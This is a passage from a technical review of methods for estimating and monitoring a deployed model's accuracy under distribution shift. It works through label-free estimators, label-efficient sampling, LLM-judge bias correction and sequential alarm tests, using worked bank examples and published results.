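Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not require the confidence scores to be calibrated. On old labelled data, the team finds the threshold κ at which the share of predictions below κ equals the error rate. It then counts predictions in the new data:

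estimated accuracy = share of new predictions with confidence above κ

The old error rate was 10%, so κ is the value that 10% of the old predictions fall below. Suppose 5% of the old predictions in group A and 30% of those in group B fall below it. In deployment, the share below κ is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, so the estimated accuracy is 80%.

ATC assumes that the number of predictions below κ keeps matching the number of errors, though the low-scoring predictions need not be the wrong ones. But if the low scores had come from 7.5% of group A and 20% of group B, they would still make up 10% of the old data but only 15% of the new data. ATC would then estimate 85% accuracy, even though the change is pure covariate shift and the threshold fitted the old data perfectly.

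ATC also counts every prediction above its threshold κ as right and every one below it as wrong. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated calibrated scores and gradually replaced high-confidence predictions with less confident ones, which lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. Average confidence tracked the fall, but ATC increasingly underestimated accuracy. Their mixture of scores puts κ at about 0.8, so a prediction with a confidence of 0.5 counts as an error, although half of such predictions are right. By the end of the simulation, ATC would estimate accuracy at about 80.6%.

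### Measuring agreement with another model

Another approach is to run a second model on the new inputs and use its rate of agreement with the first as the accuracy estimate. Garg and colleagues tested a version in which both models learn from the same training data but start from different random settings. If the models agree on 95% of the customers in group A and 70% of those in group B, the estimate is again 80%.

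This assumes the models disagree exactly as often as the deployed model is wrong. If both make the same mistake, they agree and the mistake goes uncounted. If shared mistakes raised agreement in group B to 85%, the estimate would be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 85% = 89%, which would hide almost all of the decline. Training the second model also roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

### How the four approaches compare

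Białek and colleagues compared estimators on US census data, using five yes-or-no prediction tasks in each of the 50 states. They trained models on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data and tested the estimators on 36,557 batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table gives each estimator's average error, divided by the standard deviation that chance alone produces in a batch of that size.

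| Estimator | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| DoC | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Average-confidence method, calibrated on 2016 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If performance had been stable, assuming no change would have scored about 0.8 because batches vary by chance, so PAPE comes fairly close to what is achievable. ATC was barely better than assuming no change at estimating accuracy, and worse at estimating the other two metrics. When performance had changed by less than two standard deviations, assuming no change was accurate enough, so the better estimators are most useful after large changes.

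ATC did much better on images. On natural variants of ImageNet, Garg and colleagues found an average error of 0.8 percentage points for their best version of ATC. Average confidence was off by 6.0 points and agreement by 6.2, even after a standard correction for overconfidence. Agreement did especially badly on Amazon reviews, where it was off by 17.9 points and ATC by 1.6. Importance weighting was also weak in these tests, but Garg and colleagues weighted examples only by the model's confidence, not by the full input.

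The results may conflict because image networks become overconfident on unfamiliar data, while ATC tends to underestimate accuracy when scores are calibrated. The two biases would partly cancel out on images. A team should therefore test an estimator on its own past data, once the delayed labels have arrived, before relying on it.

All the methods did badly when the new images belonged to subclasses missing from the training data, such as new dog breeds. On four such datasets, ATC's estimation error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, and the agreement method's from 20.6 to 29.6. Importance weights are undefined in the same situation, because the training data doesn't cover some of the new inputs.

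### What label-free estimates cannot detect

Now suppose a rival bank starts paying recent customers to switch. Customers who look the same as before become more likely to leave, and the model's accuracy in group B falls from 70% to 50%. This is concept drift, and true accuracy is now 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%. All four estimates stay at 80% because the only new data they use are inputs, whose distribution has not changed since the campaign.

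Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this result. For an arbitrary classifier, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine its current accuracy only if they also determine the new P(Y | X). Otherwise, at least two possible new distributions fit the observed data but imply different accuracies. Therefore, no label-free method, however much data it has, can detect a change in P(Y | X) without a further assumption about how the data may change.

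Even the choice between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift can make a large difference to the estimated accuracy. Suppose a simpler model predicts that customers will leave if they are inactive, meaning they have stopped using their card. In the old data, half of the customers left, and 90% of those who left were inactive, compared with 30% of those who stayed. The model was right for 80% of customers, and 60% of all customers were inactive. Now 78% are inactive.

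- If this is covariate shift, inactive customers are as likely to leave as before, and so are active ones. Accuracy is 0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 87.5%, or about 78%.
- If this is label shift, the share of customers who leave has risen to 80%, and both leavers and stayers behave as before. Accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

The same unlabelled data thus fits both a 2-point decline and a 6-point gain. The bank needs outside knowledge to choose between them, such as a reason to expect more departures.

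Other methods replace covariate shift with a different assumption. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the label frequencies and a few features to change together, and proves that accuracy can be identified under this assumption. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses optimal transport to match new inputs to old ones at the lowest total distance, carries the old labels over to the new inputs, and estimates how much each feature contributed to the change in performance. The method works if the recorded features have changed but the outcomes have not.

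Three papers from 2026 try to make label-free accuracy estimates more reliable. One adds an outside model, another corrects each class separately, and the third adds records from the data pipeline.

### FRAP: a foundation model as a second opinion

Two models that learned from the same data are likely to share mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, therefore compare an image classifier with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. They use CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a written description, or a similar model called SigLIP. Their method, FRAP, works as follows:

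1. Rescale CLIP's scores, which are initially almost equal across classes, until its probabilities resemble the classifier's as closely as possible on the new images.
2. Mix the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the model with the higher confidence.
3. Score the classifier by multiplying its probability for each class by the mixed probability and adding up the products.
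4. Fit a threshold on old labelled data, as in ATC, and count the new images that score below it as errors.

Suppose the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If CLIP gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the mixture is about 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 0.65. If CLIP instead favours the other class, with 0.3 and 0.7, the mixture is about 0.57 and 0.43, and the score drops to 0.54. Disagreement therefore makes FRAP more likely to count the prediction as an error.

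Li and colleagues tested FRAP on 18 combinations of image dataset and type of shift, using several network designs and random seeds. They compared it with the four approaches above and others, including COTT, which combines optimal transport with a threshold. The table shows average errors in percentage points for some of the combinations.

| New data | FRAP with CLIP | COTT | ATC (entropy version) | DoC |
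|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected small photographs | 2.14 | 11.96 | 12.67 | 11.54 |
| CIFAR-100, standard test set | 4.00 | 12.72 | 13.24 | 13.15 |
| Satellite images from new places and years | 3.42 | 8.76 | 2.33 | 3.63 |
| Handwritten digits and photographed house numbers | 12.42 | 13.81 | 13.80 | 1.96 |
| 200 ImageNet classes with artificial corruption | 9.98 | 4.38 | 6.86 | 9.06 |
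| Average of all 18 | 6.53 | 6.72 | 8.48 | 12.70 |

FRAP has the lowest average error, but its lead over COTT is small and comes from the four CIFAR combinations. On the other 14, COTT's average error is 5.2 points and FRAP's is 6.9. ATC's errors on CIFAR also look too high. The CIFAR-100 row uses the standard test set, where a threshold fitted on similar held-out images should give a nearly exact estimate, yet ATC is off by 13 points. Garg and colleagues found an ATC error of about 3 points on newly collected CIFAR-10 images, compared with 12.7 here. The baselines may therefore have performed worse than they could have.

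Further tests suggest that the foundation model accounts for only part of FRAP's performance. When random probabilities replaced CLIP's, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's own answers as the true labels gave an average error of 10.3 points. With SigLIP, the average error was 5.65 points with a fixed rescaling and 7.32 with the adaptive rescaling in step 1.

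FRAP fails where the foundation model generalises poorly, and it has been developed only for images. Using an outside model such as CLIP also does not remove the limit on label-free estimation. CLIP's output depends only on the image, so it can reveal a change in P(Y | X) only if CLIP already encodes the new relation between images and labels.

### MOVAL: separate corrections for each class

A single correction to a model's confidence can make its average confidence match its overall accuracy while leaving the confidence wrong for every class. Suppose a skin-lesion model classifies 900 images as harmless, with 95% accuracy, and 100 as dangerous, with 55% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 91%. A uniform confidence of 0.91 matches this overall accuracy but is far too high for the lesions classified as dangerous. If "dangerous" classifications grow to 30% of the model's predictions and accuracy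 within each predicted class stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 83%, while average confidence remains at 91%.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate correction for each predicted class to average confidence, DoC and ATC. ATC, for example, gets one threshold per class. MOVAL also uses several measures of confidence, including entropy, which reflects how a model spreads its probability over all classes. An ensemble then averages the corrected probabilities from three estimators.

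The tests of MOVAL covered six tasks and 6,572 test settings. Three tasks were image classification, two on artificially unbalanced versions of CIFAR and one on skin lesions from seven collections not used in training. The other three involved outlining the heart, the prostate or brain lesions in MRI scans. Some shifts came from different scanners and hospitals, and others from artificial distortions. In classification, the ensemble reduced the average error of accuracy estimates from the best existing method's 4.86 percentage points to 3.09, and that of F1 estimates from 20.63 to 14.81. In segmentation, it reduced the error of F1 estimates from 7.05 to 3.44 on two-dimensional slices and from 16.13 to 7.74 on whole volumes.

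An error of almost 15 points for F1 is still too large for many decisions. Precision estimates were worse, with an error of 24.1 points in classification, and the researchers advise confirming them with a modest labelled sample unless conditions are favourable. When the test data contained just the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, class-specific corrections reduced the error in estimated accuracy only from 27.0 to 21.7 points. The researchers also chose different combinations of estimators for different tasks, and a team with a new task would have to make that choice without labels from the new data.

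MOVAL is meant mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner. It assumes that labelling conventions stay the same and that patients come from similar populations, so it may be a poor fit for the bank, whose customer mix has changed. The MOVAL paper states that performance on unlabelled data is "not identifiable in general" without assumptions that link the old calibration to the new data.

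### Counterfactual testing: population change and data faults together

A broken data feed can look like a change in customer behaviour. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the system fails to match some users with their listening records and fills in zeros, even though those users' behaviour has not changed.

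The best estimator depends on which explanation is correct. In simulations of a real fall in listening, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.41 for optimal transport. In simulations of matching failures, the error was 0.16 for importance weighting and 0.05 for optimal transport. When both changes occurred together, the errors were 0.11 for importance weighting and 0.36 for optimal transport, and assuming no change was more accurate than either, with an error of 0.06.

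Counterfactual model testing recreates both the current data faults and the change in population on old labelled data. Pipeline records show which matches failed, how old a stored value was or which version of the software computed it. The team introduces the same faults into the old data at the rates it observes now. It then reweights the old examples to match the new population, using only features that the faults have not affected. It runs the model on the altered data and compares the predictions with the known labels.

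Suppose that, besides the campaign, a fault in a data feed blanks one feature for half of the bank's customers. In tests on old data, accuracy with the feature blank is 93% in group A and 50% in group B. Averaging customers with and without the blank gives 94% in group A and 60% in group B. Estimated overall accuracy is therefore 0.4 × 94% + 0.6 × 60% = 73.6%, and repairing the feed would gain 6.4 points. With the old customer mix, the same repair would have gained only 2.8 points, so a team that tested it without reweighting would underestimate the gain.

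Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets with known population differences and on three prediction tasks with data collected over time. They added simulated faults and compared the estimates with the model's true performance. When values were missing in the twelve datasets, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting, 5.8 for optimal transport and 3.4 for assuming no change. On the subscriber data, the average error was 3.0 points, compared with 4.9, 6.3 and 13.5 for the same three alternatives. Reweighting also improved estimates of the gain from a repair for every combination of dataset, fault type and metric.

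The combined method was not always best. When estimating the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values, it had an error of 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for assuming no change. The combined method's errors also grew as the old and new populations diverged, because the unaffected features do not capture every relevant difference between them.

In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that the team had correctly identified every fault. In another test, with four simultaneous faults, estimates improved as the team identified more of them. The combined method had lower error than importance weighting for every dataset and metric once it included at least one of them. The researchers did not test what happens when a team identifies the wrong fault, and all the faults were simulated.

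In a twelve-week trial on the subscriber data, labels took 37 days to arrive and the researchers simulated five faults. In week 6, matching failed for many users, but the tests correctly indicated that repairing this would gain little and that fixing a changed payment category would gain more. In week 8, the estimate missed a sharp drop in the model's performance. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, and the share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the previous week. The researchers did not establish the cause. A change in how likely similar subscribers were to leave would produce this kind of miss, but only new labels could confirm it.

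## Measuring accuracy with a small label budget

Detecting a change in P(Y | X) requires either newly labelled inputs or further assumptions. Labelling a random sample of current inputs gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate under any kind of drift, but it is expensive because a person has to check each input. A team can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by choosing which inputs to check, or by combining a few human labels with many model predictions.

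### Why uniform sampling wastes labels

Suppose the bank has a model that reads the amounts on scanned invoices. This week it misread 100 of 10,000, an error rate e of 1%. The bank doesn't know this, and its staff have time to check 200 invoices. In a uniform sample every invoice has the same chance of selection, and the estimate is simply the share of checked invoices that the model misread. Its standard error is

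√(e(1 − e)/n) = √(0.01 × 0.99/200) ≈ 0.70 percentage points

If a model is right on 99% of invoices and staff check a random sample of 200, they find two errors on average, and 13% of such samples contain none. The staff spend almost all of their effort confirming that the model was right. Reducing the standard error of the accuracy estimate to 0.1 percentage points on a large stream of invoices would take about 9,900 labels.

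The model's confidence can help in choosing which readings to label. Suppose it had low confidence in 1,000 readings, of which 80 are wrong, and high confidence in the other 9,000, of which 20 are wrong. A uniform sample of 200 would include about 180 of the high-confidence readings, where only one in 450 is wrong.

### Drawing likely errors more often

Importance sampling lets the bank check more of the low-confidence invoices and correct for the imbalance. As before, h(x) is 1 if the model misread invoice x and 0 if not, and the weight is p(x)/q(x), where p is now the uniform distribution over the week's invoices. After n draws, the estimate is

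ê = (1/n) Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

By the importance sampling identity, each term has an expected value of e, so the estimate is unbiased if every misread invoice has some chance of selection. Because h² = h, its variance is

Var(ê) = (1/n) [Σ p(x)² h(x)/q(x) − e²]

When q = p, the variance is e(1 − e)/n, the same as for a uniform sample. It is lower when q is larger than p for most of the errors.

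If the bank draws half of its labels from each group, the importance weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for low-confidence invoices and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for confident ones. On average, the staff find 8 errors in the first group and 0.22 in the second, so the average estimate is (8 × 0.2 + 0.22 × 1.8)/200 = 1%, the true rate. The sum in the variance formula is 0.5 × 8% × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.22% × 1.8² = 0.0052, so the standard error is √((0.0052 − 0.0001)/200), or about 0.50 points. A uniform sample would need about 390 labels to reach the same standard error.

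Favouring likely errors more strongly can make the estimate less precise. If 180 of the 200 labels went to the low-confidence group, each labelled invoice in the confident group would have a weight of 9. A single error among them would add 4.5 points to the estimate, and the standard error would be 0.97 points. Drawing each invoice in proportion to its probability of error sends 80% of the labels to the low-confidence group and gives a standard error of 0.70 points, no better than uniform sampling. The best proposal draws in proportion to the square root of that probability. It sends 40% of the labels to the low-confidence group and gives a standard error of 0.49 points, only slightly better than the even split.

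Suppose drift swaps the error counts, leaving 20 errors in the low-confidence group and 80 in the confident group. This could happen if suppliers adopt a new layout that the model misreads with high confidence, while previously difficult invoices become rarer. The even split still gives an unbiased estimate, but its standard error rises to about 0.86 points, worse than the 0.70 of a uniform sample.

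An unbiased estimate can also be far too low in many samples. After the swap, 41% of samples would contain no error from the confident group. In those samples the estimate would be around 0.2%, and the bank would conclude that the model had improved. In the remaining samples, each error from the confident group adds 0.9 points to the estimate, which brings the average across all samples back to the true 1%.

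The largest weight limits the harm from such a change, because Σ p(x)²h(x)/q(x) cannot exceed that weight times e. With an even split and an error rate of 1%, the standard error stays below 0.95 points wherever the errors move. With 180 labels in the low-confidence group, the standard error could reach 2.1 points. A simple precaution is to draw half of the sample uniformly and compute the weights from the combined proposal, so no weight exceeds 2.

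### Stratified importance sampling

A random sample may contain too many invoices from one supplier by chance. Stratified sampling prevents this by fixing in advance how many labels each group, or stratum, receives. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine it with importance sampling as follows:

1. Split the batch into strata using information that needs no labels, such as the predicted class or the model version. Let P_j be the share of the batch in stratum j.
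2. Give stratum j a share P_j of the n labels.
3. Score each input by a measure s(x) such as the model's uncertainty, and set q(x) proportional to s(x)^k. The exponent k, between 0.25 and 1 in their tests, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores.
4. Rescale q within each stratum so that it sums to 1, and draw the inputs to label.
5. Compute the importance sampling estimate ê_j in each stratum and combine them: ê = Σ P_j ê_j.

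A team can allocate labels in proportion to stratum size, because the ideal allocation depends on how much the errors vary within each stratum, which the team cannot know without labels.

Two theorems compare this method with its two ingredients. Both assume that every input has some chance of selection within its stratum, that the weighted errors have finite variance, and that the allocation is proportional. Let e_j be the error rate in stratum j and V_j the variance of one weighted error drawn there. Stratified importance sampling beats ordinary stratified sampling if

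Σ P_j [V_j − e_j(1 − e_j)] < 0

The uneven drawing may therefore do harm in some strata, as long as the gains in others outweigh it.

The comparison with plain importance sampling also depends on Q_j, the share of labels that plain importance sampling would send to stratum j. The published condition omits a factor of P_j/Q_j, so it is exact only when the two shares are equal. With the factor restored, stratification does at least as well if

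Σ P_j (P_j/Q_j − 1)V_j + [Σ P_j² e_j²/Q_j − e²] ≥ 0

The part in square brackets is the variation between strata that stratification removes, and it is never negative. The first part can be negative if plain importance sampling allocates extra labels to the strata where errors vary most. If Q_j equals P_j for every j, the first part is zero and stratification is never worse than plain importance sampling.

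In the invoice example, proportional allocation protects against drift but gives up most of the gain from importance sampling. If the two confidence groups are the strata and all invoices within a group are equally likely to be labelled, the low-confidence group receives only 20 labels. The standard error is then 0.68 points, compared with 0.50 for plain importance sampling. After the error counts swap, it is 0.70, compared with 0.86. The bank could do better by using suppliers as strata, since the proposal can then still favour low-confidence invoices within each supplier.

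Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six datasets. The table shows relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of uniform sampling divided by that of the method. A value of 9 means that uniform sampling would need about nine times as many labels to reach the same error.

| Dataset | Model's error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Stratified importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
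| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Industrial data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Digits, a smaller digit dataset | 3.78% | 40 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The largest gains came on the two datasets where errors were rarest. At an error rate near 19%, a uniform sample already contains plenty of errors, so there is less to gain. The breast cancer result supports combining the methods. On that dataset, the proposal predicted errors poorly and plain importance sampling did worse than uniform sampling at most budgets, but the combined method stayed between 1.51 and 1.68 at all eight budgets tested.

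The combined method did less well in other tests. On Digits with 80 labels, its relative efficiency was 2.20, compared with 3.44 for plain importance sampling. The two methods were practically equal on CIFAR-10 with 750 labels and on the industrial data with 2,500. The credit-default figure of 1.42 is the best result from eight label budgets. At four of the others, the combined method fell below 1, including 0.93 with 300 labels and 0.87 with 600, and the average over all eight was about 1.09. In theory, relative efficiency should hardly depend on the budget here, so this variation is probably noise and the true gain is small.

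The exponent k can matter more than the choice of method. On MNIST with 100 labels, raising k from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the combined method's relative efficiency from 8.97 to 14.36, while adaptive importance sampling, which updates the proposal as labels arrive, reached 10.31. A team has to choose k before it has the labels, though it can use older labelled batches as a guide. All six datasets were static, so the experiments did not cover a case like the swapped error counts, where the score no longer predicts the errors.

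### Active testing

Earlier methods chose which test inputs to label one at a time, so that each label could improve the next choice. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the correct outputs. They estimate the deployed model's loss on each unlabelled input by comparing its predictions with the surrogate's. They then draw the next input with probability proportional to this estimate, obtain its label and, if computing time allows, retrain the surrogate.

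The weights must account for the fact that no input is drawn twice. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N inputs, the weight is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1]

where q_m is the probability with which the method chose that input from the N − m + 1 still unlabelled. A uniform draw makes the bracket zero and the weight 1. If the first of 200 inputs from a pool of 10,000 had five times the uniform chance, its weight would be about 0.22, close to the 0.2 of ordinary importance sampling.

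On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling to estimate the loss equally precisely. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it needed about half as many. The saving was similar for estimating accuracy on CIFAR-10. But when the surrogate estimates only the probability of an error, sampling in proportion to the square root of that probability is better for measuring accuracy than sampling in proportion to expected loss, as in the invoice example.

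Using the deployed model as its own surrogate can fail. With an image classifier trained on only 250 Fashion-MNIST images, sampling by the classifier's own uncertainty gave less accurate estimates than uniform sampling. Such a network makes some mistakes with high confidence, and these are rarely selected but receive very large weights when they are. A random forest, a collection of decision trees, was the best surrogate in this test, probably because its mistakes differed from the network's. Kossen and colleagues also gave every input a minimum probability of selection, which keeps the weights bounded. They found that a popular rule for choosing training labels did poorly here because it avoids inputs with inherently noisy labels, which still count towards a model's error.

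Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) tested the approach under drift in a sequel, *Active Surrogate Estimators*. They trained a digit classifier on 2,000 images with no sevens, then estimated its loss on 60,000 images that included them. The weighted estimates sometimes jumped when the method drew an ambiguous or mislabelled image for which it had predicted a low loss. Their new estimator instead takes an unweighted average of the surrogate's predicted loss over the whole pool and uses the labels only to retrain the surrogate. Its errors were smaller throughout the comparison, but it isn't guaranteed to be unbiased, so its accuracy depends on how well the surrogate learns the new data.

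On ordinary image data without drift, this estimator beat the weighted one without using any test labels, so it had the same limits there as other label-free estimates. In the experiment with the missing sevens, both estimators did poorly unless the surrogate was retrained on new labels.

### Searching for drift in one region

An estimate of overall accuracy can miss concept drift that affects only a small share of inputs. Suppose one supplier sends 1% of the bank's invoices, and the model starts misreading half of that supplier's invoices. The overall error rate rises by only about 0.5 percentage points, and a uniform sample of 200 invoices contains two from that supplier on average.

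Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, developed PASS for models that predict a number. At each step, PASS divides the label budget between two tasks:

- Exploitation checks areas where the model has recently done badly. PASS picks a past labelled input with probability proportional to its squared prediction error, then requests labels for inputs close to it.
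- Exploration checks areas that PASS has neglected. It divides the input space into cells and proposes cells at random. The longer a cell has gone without a label, the more likely PASS is to accept it, so no cell stays unvisited for ever.

PASS then computes the spread of the new prediction errors, or the average of the largest ones, and smooths it over time. In the simulations, the smoothed value is 0.2 times the current excess over the normal level plus 0.8 times the previous smoothed value. Any current value below normal counts as zero excess. PASS raises an alarm when the smoothed value exceeds a limit.

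Pyeon and colleagues simulated four functions with two to eight inputs and shifted the output in 1% of the input space. They allowed 20 labels per step and set the alarm threshold so that false alarms came every 200 steps on average. With half the labels used for exploration, PASS detected abrupt drift about 39% sooner than uniform sampling. It took about 21 steps to detect a shift of three times the normal noise. A shift equal to the noise took 124–147 steps, not much less than the average time between false alarms. Cutting exploration to 20% of the labels reduced the delay to 16–19 steps for the larger shift and 105–120 for the smaller one. More exploration is still useful when the drift covers a wider area or could appear in several places.

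They also tested PASS on British electricity prices, using 2020 as the stable period and the energy crisis of 2022 as the test. The model predicted prices from the hour of the day and the share of solar power. PASS used only 8 of each day's 48 half-hourly prices, yet it detected changes around 9 March and 16 August, much as monitoring all 48 did. Uniform sampling with 8 prices a day found only the August change. PASS had concentrated its labels around 4 to 5 p.m., when prices departed most from the 2020 pattern. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single price series with only two alarms to compare.

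PASS finds drift but does not measure overall accuracy. It seeks out inputs with large errors and applies no importance weights, so the average error in its sample is higher than the model's overall error. It also assumes that a team can get a label for almost any input it chooses. The bank can check only invoices it has received, so it would have to use the one closest to the input PASS selects. It is sensible to use part of the label budget for this search and part for a separate random sample to estimate the error rate.

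### Correcting a model judge with a few human labels

Labels are especially expensive for language models, because a person may have to read a long answer to decide whether it is acceptable. Many teams therefore use a second language model as a judge, which can assess thousands of answers cheaply but makes systematic errors. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the judges it tested favoured whichever of two answers came first. Judges could also favour longer answers that were no clearer or more accurate. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge does not remove these biases.

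Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. Let J be the judge's verdict on an answer and H the human verdict, each 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The judge assesses N answers, and both the judge and people assess a separate random sample of n. Then

estimate = (average of J over the N answers) + (average of H − J over the n answers)

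Suppose the bank's chatbot has given 10,000 answers, and the judge accepts 90% of them. Staff check another 200. The judge accepts 184 of these, or 92%, but the staff accept 168, or 84%. The judge's rate is 8 points too high, so the estimate is 90% − 8% = 82%. The human labels alone would have given 84%. The estimate is lower because the judge's verdicts suggest that the 200 answers were slightly better than the rest.

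*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size and derives its variance. If a is the share of answers the judge accepts, D the share on which judge and human disagree, and B the judge's bias, the variance is

a(1 − a)/N + (D − B²)/n

If the staff and the judge disagreed on 20 of the 200 answers, D = 0.10. The first term is tiny because N is large, and the standard error is about 2.2 points. With the human labels alone, the standard error is 2.6 points, and reducing it to 2.2 would take about 280 labels, or about 80 more than are needed with the judge.

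A judge is less useful when errors are rare. If 99% of answers are acceptable, the variance with human labels alone is 0.0099/n. Using an unbiased judge that disagrees with people on 2% of answers raises the variance to about 0.02/n and the standard error by more than 40%. To reduce the variance, such a judge must be wrong less often than the chatbot it assesses, unless its errors follow a useful pattern.

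A refinement reduces this risk by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a factor η between 0 and 1:

estimate = η · (average of J over N) + (average of H − ηJ over n)

With η = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with η = 1, it is the original formula. The team chooses the value that gives the lowest variance. J can also be the deployed model's own confidence that its prediction is right, rather than a language model's output. In that case, the team uses a few labels to correct the accuracy estimate it gets by averaging those confidences.

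*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) tested the refined version on a public benchmark of shopping searches, estimating what share of the top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labelled examples alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding judgements by Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, on 60,000 searches cost $946 and reduced the error to 3.50, roughly what 18 more human-labelled examples would have achieved. Using Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, instead cost $79 and gave an error of 3.86.

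Divekar found that 3,000 judged searches gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000, so most of that money was unnecessary. Beyond 3,000, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample, and more model judgements cannot reduce it. At the same price per search, 3,000 judgements by Sonnet would have cost about $47.

Divekar also used the method to compare three versions of a live search system, using 8,400 model judgements and 100 human labels, which took two hours to produce. The judge's uncorrected scores were too high for all three versions and did not distinguish between them. The corrected estimates gave a clear ranking, which a test on live customers confirmed. The best version increased daily sales by about 4.1%.

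Teams can combine this correction with importance sampling by having people label more of the answers that the judge is likely to get wrong. They then apply an importance weight to each difference H − J. Suppose the judge has low confidence on about 20% of the chatbot's answers and disagrees with people on 42% of those, but on only 2% of the rest. If staff draw half of their 200 answers from each group, the standard error falls from 2.2 points to about 1.7. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for choosing which inputs to send to the more expensive rater. It finds that the benefit depends on how often the cheap rater is wrong, how much the expensive rater's scores vary, and whether the cheap rater errs more often on some inputs than on others.

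Drift can make the correction inaccurate if the human labels are old. Suppose the staff checked their 200 answers in spring, when the judge's acceptance rate was 8 points too high. By November, customers are asking about a new type of account, and the rate is 15 points too high. If the judge still accepts 90% of answers, the corrected estimate remains 82%, but the true figure is 75%. Importance weights can adapt the spring labels to November's questions if only the mix of questions and answers has changed. If the judge or the standard for a good answer has changed too, the staff have to check a new sample.

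## Alarms for harmful change with limited false positives

A team that re-estimates a model's accuracy after every batch needs an alarm rule that accounts for all the checks together, because each check is another chance for random noise to look like a decline.

### The hypothesis under test

The starting point for the methods below is a test that Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) proposed in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Let e₀ be the model's error rate at release, τ the tolerance, and ē_t the average of the true error rates over the first t predictions since release. The two hypotheses are

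H₀: ē_t ≤ e₀ + τ at every t

H₁: ē_t > e₀ + τ at some t

An alarm is false if H₀ is true. The team chooses a limit c, such as 5%, and requires that

P(an alarm is ever raised, if H₀ is true) ≤ c

Suppose the bank's fraud filter had an error rate of 1.5% at release and the bank tolerates an increase of 0.5 percentage points. A rise to 1.9% should not trigger an alarm, even if the inputs have changed, but a lasting rise to 2.5% should.

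Earlier sequential tests checked for any departure from stable data. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated one of these tests, the conformal test martingale, under slow drift, it behaved much the same whether or not the drift was harmful.

### Why repeated checks break an ordinary test

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once, on a sample size fixed in advance. If the model's error rate is unchanged and the team tests all the data so far after each of 10 equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. That chance rises to about 37% after 100 batches and approaches 100% if monitoring never stops. The test's margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of observations, but the largest random swings in the measured error rate shrink slightly more slowly, so one eventually crosses the margin.

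Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among the checks restores validity but keeps the margin wide. If each check gets half the allowance of the one before, the margin stops shrinking, however much data arrives. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried an allowance proportional to 1/i² for the i-th check. The margin then kept shrinking but stayed wider than that of a test designed for continual checking, because the correction does not account for how much successive checks overlap.

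### A test that allows continual checking

One such design treats the test as a series of bets against H₀. The bank starts with an imaginary €1. After each labelled payment, it multiplies the money by 1.25 if the prediction was wrong and by 0.9949 if it was right. If the error rate is exactly 2%, the expected multiplier is 0.02 × 1.25 + 0.98 × 0.9949 ≈ 1, so the bets are fair. If the error rate is lower, the bank loses money on average.

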